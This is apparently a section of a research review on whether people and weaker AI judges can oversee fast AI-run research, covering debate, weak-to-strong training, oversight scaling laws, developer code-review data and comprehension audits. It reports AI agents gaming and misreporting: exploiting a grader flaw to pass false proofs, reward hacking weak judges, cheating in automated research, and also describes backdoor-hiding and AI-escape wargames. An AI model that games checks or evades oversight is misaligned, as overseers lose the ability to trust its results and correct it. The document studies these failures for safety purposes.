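Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a simulated mathematics conference held that year, in which Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 AI agents 71 problems. The agents could message each other and read a shared library of accepted solutions, and their instructions forbade cheating. They solved 37 problems in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes false proofs spread until all the remaining problems counted as solved.

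About 9% of the agents cheated readily, and another 5% cheated after hesitating. Some had seen the grader accept false proofs and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff, so the delay in enforcing the rule led to more cheating. Another 62% never noticed. The other 24% objected, and some of them reported the flaw and proposed ways to fix it.

The objecting agents could not remove a false proof, and people read their complaints only after the experiment was over, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). The researchers had let the experiment run, so it doesn't test how well people would respond if they were trying to intervene. But 27 minutes is long enough for an engineer on duty to read a message and switch off a grader.

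### From cockpits to research review

One way to test which of these failures came from speed is to consider what would have happened if the machines had been slower. A 25-millisecond crash slowed down 40 times would last a second, about the shortest time in which most people can notice something and react. Slowing it further would eventually let people intervene, so speed was the obstacle. If Knight's server had traded at a tenth of the speed, it would have lost less money in the same 45 minutes, but the staff would have been just as confused. A slower pointer would probably have made the job more boring for Mackworth's watchers. At the simulated conference, also at a tenth of the speed, the cheating would have taken four and a half hours instead of 27 minutes, which would help only if somebody read the complaints during that time.

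Reaction times matter little in research review, where people usually have hours or weeks. Unlike a driver leaving the lane, a reviewer can also reread a document, ask a colleague or look again the next day. The takeover figures apply to AI research only where an agent can do irreversible damage within seconds, such as by deleting data or sending a model's weights outside the company. Software has to guard against such damage, as it does in aircraft and markets.

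The vigilance results apply in part to people overseeing AI. Reading code takes more thought than watching a pointer, and reviewers can stop when they like, so the half-hour figure may not apply. But someone who approves hundreds of similar requests in a row, nearly all of them harmless, has a job much like that of Mackworth's watchers. Fewer requests, regular breaks and planted faults should help reviewers stay attentive.

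Automation bias probably applies best to overseeing AI because it doesn't depend on a deadline. The people in Parasuraman's experiment missed failures because they had other work to do and the machine was usually right. Engineers at AI companies are in the same situation, and more time for review won't help if they spend it on something else. An AI's written summary may make this worse, since a reviewer who reads only the summary sees no evidence against it.

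These experiments are least informative about the effects of volume, because few of them gave people more material than they could read, week after week, and then counted the serious errors that got through. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They found that output had grown in leading open-source AI projects while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. Reviewers may be skimming, or the code may have fewer faults to comment on.

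The studies of people therefore give the Tracking premise only limited support. People can't keep up with machines in real time, but most of the failures described here would have happened with slower machines too. They came from boredom, misplaced trust, lack of practice and warnings that didn't reach anyone with the power and knowledge to act. Giving reviewers a month instead of a day doesn't by itself fix any of these problems, but it does give them time to build the checks, keep up their skills and find out who is responsible for reading complaints.

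## Experiments with weaker judges overseeing stronger AI

Some of the reviewers could be AIs. A company can start a fresh copy for every document, so no reviewer gets tired, and it can run as many copies as it can pay for. But the system that most needs oversight is usually the newest and most capable one, so any AI reviewer that people already trust is likely to be weaker.

### Ways to supervise through AI

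In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as a method that builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a long change to an AI's training code is safe. She splits the question into smaller ones about each part of the code, has copies of the current AI answer them, and combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder question.

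Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling the same year. In this method, people score a sample of an AI's work, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the AI trains to earn high predicted scores. When the work becomes too hard for people to judge unaided, AIs trained in earlier rounds help them, for example by summarising a long report or checking its figures.

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from examples that a weak model has labelled. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the task without copying the weak model's mistakes. In experiments, the weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI that knows more than they do.

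The last proposal is a chain. A trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next.

| Proposal | What people do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Split questions and combine the answers | For a sample of questions in each round |
| Recursive reward modelling | Score work with help from AI | For a sample of work in each round |
| Debate | Decide which side is right | For a sample of debates |
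| Weak-to-strong training | Label examples | Before each training run |
| Chain of overseers | Check the first overseer | Once, plus any later spot checks |

People could keep to these schedules however fast the AI works, because they see only a sample. Whether a sample is enough depends on how well the AIs do the rest, which researchers have tested mostly with debate.

### Debate with people and models as judges

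A person who asks an AI a question today usually gets one answer from one model, which will defend that answer if challenged. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and compare it with debate. In 2023 experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues, human judges made many of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found much smaller gains that year when weak models judged tasks such as mathematics and coding and no information was hidden from them. Part of the gain in Khan's study may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge had never seen.

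In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on human judges, arranging for about half of them to start with the wrong general idea about the topic. The ten topics were scientific and technological ones that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

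Debate helped these judges, but their 57.6% accuracy was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this claim.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. In diverse panels the reverse was true, which gives some support to using different models to check each other.

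Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. They tried five pairs of models:

| Stronger model | Weaker judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
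|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | No significant change |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | No significant change |

The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. People similarly check less when they work with a machine that is usually reliable.

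Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This matters in training because an AI rewarded for wrong work learns to produce more of it. A single critique was as good as a longer exchange, so the method requires less work. The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but with only five pairs, it needs more tests. A company could still check both conditions before relying on a critic.

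A very weak judge may do better if the two stronger models it oversees cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. A drawback of cooperation is that a judge who is shown a consensus has nobody to point out an error both models share.

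### Training under a weaker judge

These experiments tested whether a judge could recognise a right answer. In training, the AI also learns from every verdict, so over thousands of rounds it can find out which wrong answers the judge accepts, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems under a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that never saw the correct answers. In one version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes, so six votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, who saw the solution first and received 1 minus the solver's reward.

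Without the critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while the share of problems it got right fell. With the critic, accuracy reached a peak of 74.7% and stayed close to it, while the other version peaked at 72.6%. A model that trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the difference. The judge itself could solve only 66.7% of the problems.

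The lack of a decline in accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on a task where nobody knows the right answers, there is no way to see accuracy start to fall and stop the training in time.

The result depended on a word limit that people had to find by trial and error. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that a model trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless people add such restrictions. People didn't judge any debates in their experiment, but they had to design the game and notice when one player was winning unfairly. They noticed because they had the correct answers to compare with the verdicts.

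### Weak teachers and automated researchers

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the trained model did nearly as well as GPT-3.5 and far better than the model that supplied the labels.

Researchers measure how well a strong model learns from a weaker teacher by the share of the performance gap it recovers. If the teacher scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered 15 of those points, or 75% of the gap.

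Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to improve this figure with AI agents. Two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods, using two small models, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, trying their own ideas and sharing results, and recovered 97%. The work cost about $18,000.

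The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems they had not worked on, but only 47% on coding. It made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system, probably because the agents had exploited peculiarities of the small models and their data. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, and concluded that people still need to inspect both the results and the methods.

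Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems, choosing ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any result, and another AI compared the paper with the code.

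The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

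The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers had one attempt each and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150.

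Choosing the tests takes few hours but is difficult. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't work elsewhere. Monitoring also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, though nobody knows how much it missed. The cheating included training on material that imitated the tests and resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### Judging which research is worth doing

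Much safety research has no score to improve, so someone has to decide whether a proposed experiment would reveal anything important. A company that wants AIs to run its safety research would have to delegate that decision to them too.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such decisions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements and score again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The models had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

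The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%. Almost all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other work.

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The human standard is also uncertain. Before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

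*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger test, found a similar result. It gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with 2026 papers in the same fields. The agents often found directions that researchers later pursued but were much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the agents' ideas were less likely to succeed. Researchers don't always choose the best ideas, but the experts rated the agents' most unusual proposals lowest, so they did not think researchers had overlooked good ones.

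Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor research taste by trying huge numbers of ideas cheaply. This worked when each idea received a reliable score within hours. Without such a score, trying more ideas only adds work for whoever has to choose between them.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a weaker AI would succeed in overseeing a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to get past it, and gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess. If the opponent's rating is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

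1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>).

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and with a 400-point disadvantage it wins one game in 11.

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent in each of four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, a second AI tries to stop it, and a third decides what happens.

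Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating, which comes from people voting on models' answers. From the trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher:

| Game | How skill changes as models become more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
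| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, the fault's author faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer improves, the escaping AI doesn't | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge can be right half the time by guessing. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

These percentages are extrapolated from rating gaps of at most 274 points, since the models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. The models were also instructed to play a deceiver, and a model that describes an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. AI models often recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in such experiments is weak evidence of how they will behave in real use.

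### Short steps and compounding errors

An overseer that can't cope with a large gap might manage several small ones, which is the reason for building a chain. Adding a step makes each step easier, but it also adds another chance to fail, since every step has to succeed. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

The calculation is simple if skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Let *G* be the whole gap, *n* the number of equal steps, and *A* the overseer's advantage against an opponent of the same general ability. The chance that every step succeeds is

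[1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*G*/*n* − *A*)/400</sup>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table uses this formula for a gap of 800 points:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chain succeeds, if the overseer has no advantage | Chain succeeds, if it has an 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 5 | 160 | 0.2% | 88% |
| 20 | 40 | About 1 in 12 million | 78% |

With an 800-point advantage, the overseer beats an equally capable opponent 99% of the time, and five oversight steps are best. Twenty steps are worse because the small risk at each step adds up. Without an advantage, every extra step makes oversight less likely to succeed. The argument that each overseer need only bridge a small capability gap therefore holds only for tasks where checking is much easier than cheating. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps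 were best for moderate gaps, and a chain of overseers didn't help with large ones.

The speed of self-improvement matters here too. Suppose each new generation of AI needs a fresh round of oversight, and each round has a 5% chance of a failure that nobody can undo. By the formula that Engels and colleagues give, the chance of having kept control falls to half after

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95 = 13.5 rounds.

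With equally good overseers, that takes nearly seven years if a new generation arrives every six months, but about three months if one arrives every week.

People can limit how errors compound over a long task by checking the work at intervals. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a task of 100 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.6%. If people check the work at least every 13 steps, which takes eight checks, and each check corrects 99% of the errors it meets, the chance that no check leaves an error behind is at least 96%. If the checks catch only half the errors, that guaranteed minimum falls to about 11%, so the outcome can depend on the quality of a few human reviews.

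Those reviews also get harder with each more capable system in the chain. Someone checking the fiftieth system has to judge work far beyond what the first could do.

### Where the first overseer's trust comes from

The first overseer in a chain has no earlier overseer to check it, so people must trust it for some other reason. Critics object that this leaves the original problem unsolved, because a hidden fault in the first overseer can pass to all the rest. Supporters can answer that the first overseer may be weak enough for people to test thoroughly, and too weak to deceive them for long.

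This is a good answer for the first system but doesn't carry over to the second. Short steps help when the overseer lacks ability, but they don't correct a mistake that every overseer shares. If each overseer trains the next, the first one's mistake can pass to all of them, however similar their skills are. The games also test only whether an overseer can catch a disguised opponent, while the calculation assumes that the opponent can then be made trustworthy enough to oversee the next one.

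Li and colleagues prove that if a system could leave exactly the same records whether or not it had drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only those records can always tell whether it has drifted. Adding more such monitors doesn't help. Their example is an invented reference in a scientific paper, which can look exactly like a real one. Any number of AI reviewers could read the paper without noticing the invented reference unless one of them looked it up.

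The result requires information from outside the system. An AI can look that information up, so a person isn't needed at every check, but people have to decide which outside source counts. That decision is easy when checking a reference, but nobody knows what to look up to determine whether a successor's goals match people's.

The Delegation premise is therefore too strong for work that people can score. AI critics and automated researchers already do much of that work, while people choose the tests, set the rules and look for cheating, which takes far less time than following everything the AIs do. The premise remains plausible for choosing research directions and judging a successor's aims, where AI judges are poor or nobody can tell how good they are. Companies have done little public testing of the proposals in either kind of work, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of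 a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

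## What AI developers report about human review of AI-run research

AI companies publish much more about how much work their models do than about how well people check that work. The figures on the amount of work still matter for oversight because they show how much there is to check and how fast that amount is growing.

### How much work the models do

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in June 2026. They cover the code its engineers merge into the shared codebase that the company's products and research run on.

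| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up Claude achieves in a small model's training code | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
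| Claude suggests a better next step than the researcher took | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the training code in the fourth row run four times as fast. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

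The share of Anthropic's code that AI writes depends on what the company counts. In January an Anthropic spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code that nobody merges. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. None of these percentages measures how much of the code people read.

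Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks is also too high. But lines of code are a better measure of a reviewer's workload, because the reviewer has to read the unnecessary code too.

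By August, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do all this without understanding the work. OpenAI publishes similar data, including how quickly its researchers run experiments and how often they intervene in tasks of different lengths. Frequent interventions might mean people are following the work closely, or only that they notice when a program crashes.

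### Who still reads the code

Anthropic reported in June that human code review had already become a bottleneck, so at least some code was still waiting for people to read it.

Claude now reviews every proposed code change at Anthropic before anyone can merge it. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Some very good engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it would be a poor replacement because it would have missed the other two-thirds. The test also does not show how well Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote, where the reviewer may share the author's blind spots.

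Some people at the leading companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic on the third step of a scale of AI adoption, where automatic reviews check the code and people deal only with exceptions. On the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

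These are individual accounts, and practice probably varies between teams. A team that trains models may review the AI's work much more carefully than one that builds internal tools.

Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per line of code fell in open-source projects, using data up to June 2026. They used open-source projects because reviewers' comments there are public, while outsiders can't inspect the companies' private code. The rate was far lower still for accounts that submit code automatically.

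The comment rate can fall without people reviewing less. If reviewers used to write 10 comments on 1,000 lines and now write 20 on 8,000, they are commenting twice as much, but the rate has dropped from 10 per thousand lines to 2.5. Engineers may also correct an agent privately before it submits anything, or an automatic reviewer may already have found the simple mistakes. The data show that human comments have not kept pace with the code, but finding out whether this lets more faults through would require counting the faults.

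### Progress at about twice the old rate

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare Anthropic's recent progress with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

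| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. All the estimates are for well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how they relate to messier work.

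METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes add up, a company moving at twice its old pace would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

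Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up competitors. METR received no compensation apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

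The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts have differed. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though the work was still going less than twice as fast. A confidential version of the same report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

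METR (2026) had also disagreed with Anthropic's evidence earlier, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions. A staff survey in the report was too small, and its questions too coarse, to show much about the overall risk.

Outsiders who test only released models may also be late to notice an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included newer models that Anthropic was using internally.

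### Twice the progress, perhaps ten times the work

A safety board that meets every three months would now have to consider as much progress at each meeting as used to take six months. It could make up for this by meeting every six weeks, but the amount of work behind that progress has probably grown to much more than double.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

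1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If the growth in compute has not sped up, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Discovering methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
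3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up from internal models at about 12 times. The agreement between this figure and the calculation is weak support, because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them and the square root in the calculation's second step is an assumption. If research needs researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, no amount of extra labour alone would double progress.

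If Cotra is roughly right, a researcher now does in one week what used to take ten. A manager who still spends an hour a week reviewing that work would have six minutes for what used to be a week's work.

### What a time horizon measures

METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It gives the same tasks to people and models, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself may take much less time than the person.

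In June, Anthropic reported that the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months. METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could then measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it grows

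2<sup>12 ÷ 4</sup> = 8 times in a year.

This growth could make each review much longer. A model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so someone has to find out which ones it got wrong. If checking a task takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, a 16-hour task takes 1.6 hours to check. After a year of growth at this rate, a task at the new horizon would take 12.8 hours to check. On METR's tasks, a program can often check the work, which is one reason researchers can measure the trend.

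Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Recent models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so this effect doesn't explain their latest gains.

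Real research seems to be much harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolated from METR's results with those from OpenAI's and Google's internal work. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference probably comes from the extrapolation, and part from the vague instructions and unclear goals of real work. People still have to step in on much shorter tasks than the extrapolated figures suggest, which gives them regular chances to notice problems.

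METR has tested models on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work that AI does worst is therefore also work that no program can check, so people will have to keep reviewing it.

### Measuring the oversight itself

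Figures on speed and output say little about whether anyone is doing the checking. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, several of which would help to estimate the oversight gap. Each can mislead:

| What to record | What it helps to estimate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How much time researchers spend on oversight | Oversight achieved | An hour of skimming counts as much as an hour of careful reading |
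| Share of AI-written work with defects, by how closely people reviewed it | The gap itself | Some defects take months to appear |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Oversight needed | Better detection raises the count |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Oversight needed | AI may rarely use a permission |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Both | Staff may not know how far AI shaped their view |

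Chan and colleagues expect the lists of permissions and the records of researchers' time to be among the easiest measures to start with. Comparing defects takes the most effort, because the company has to record how closely someone reviewed each piece of work and then track what happens to it.

Automation can also give people more time for oversight. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it. If Claude takes over the writing, she can review for 40 hours. Reviewing three times as much code as carefully as before would take 30 hours, leaving her 10 to spare. Reviewing eight times as much would take 80 hours, so with only 40 she could give each line half the attention it used to get.

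She also has to spend the freed time on review. Chan and colleagues warn that she could use it to advance capabilities instead, which would create more work to oversee. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, which would have given some idea of the company's priorities. Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

### What defects and incidents would show

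The most direct way to test whether reading less code worsens oversight is to count the mistakes that get through. Suppose a company used to merge a million lines of code a quarter with 100 serious defects, and now merges eight million with 400. The code has half as many serious defects per line, but users encounter four times as many in total. For an AI that helps build its successor, the total matters more, because a single bad enough defect could do lasting damage.

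Comparing closely read code with unread code can be misleading because engineers read the riskiest changes most carefully. The code they read may therefore contain more defects even if reading helps. A company could avoid this problem by having people thoroughly examine a random sample of changes after automatic review and count the serious faults that the automatic review missed.

If people examined 1,000 randomly chosen changes and found no serious faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a sample this size would contain none about 5% of the time. A company that merges 100,000 changes a year could therefore have as many as 300 serious faults. To rule out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 changes, it would need a far larger sample or some other kind of check.

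Incidents reveal only the faults that cause visible trouble. When a website crashes, the company knows within minutes, but a flaw in the code that prepares training data might only make the next model slightly worse or slightly less honest. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such a flaw may be impossible to detect in the finished model, and that fixing it means retraining the model. A year without incidents is therefore better evidence about the reliability of a company's current products than about the safety of its future models.

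### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test the reviewers rather than the code. The auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to the way a company trains its models. The people responsible for it would learn of the audit only when the auditors scheduled a meeting, which would be too soon for them to catch up. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes.

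Each important part of the design, code and process must have at least one person in the group who can explain it, but no one has to know everything. The auditors don't expect anyone to explain a model's behavior more deeply than anyone in the industry understands it. If the group fails, the company must hold back any system that depends on the work until the group can explain that work.

The audits rely on sampling. If people would fail on a share *f* of the company's work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

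1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and with a rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method is suited to detecting a general loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues worry about, but it would probably miss a single team that had lost track of one dangerous project. They suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as large changes with few human comments.

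An audit measures whether researchers understand the work, not whether the work is correct. Researchers may pass because they understand an experiment that is itself mistaken. They might also fail because they can't explain how a piece of code works, even if a proof checker has verified it and the proof may be better evidence of correctness than their explanation. Audits are most useful where no such check exists, which includes most decisions about how to train a successor.

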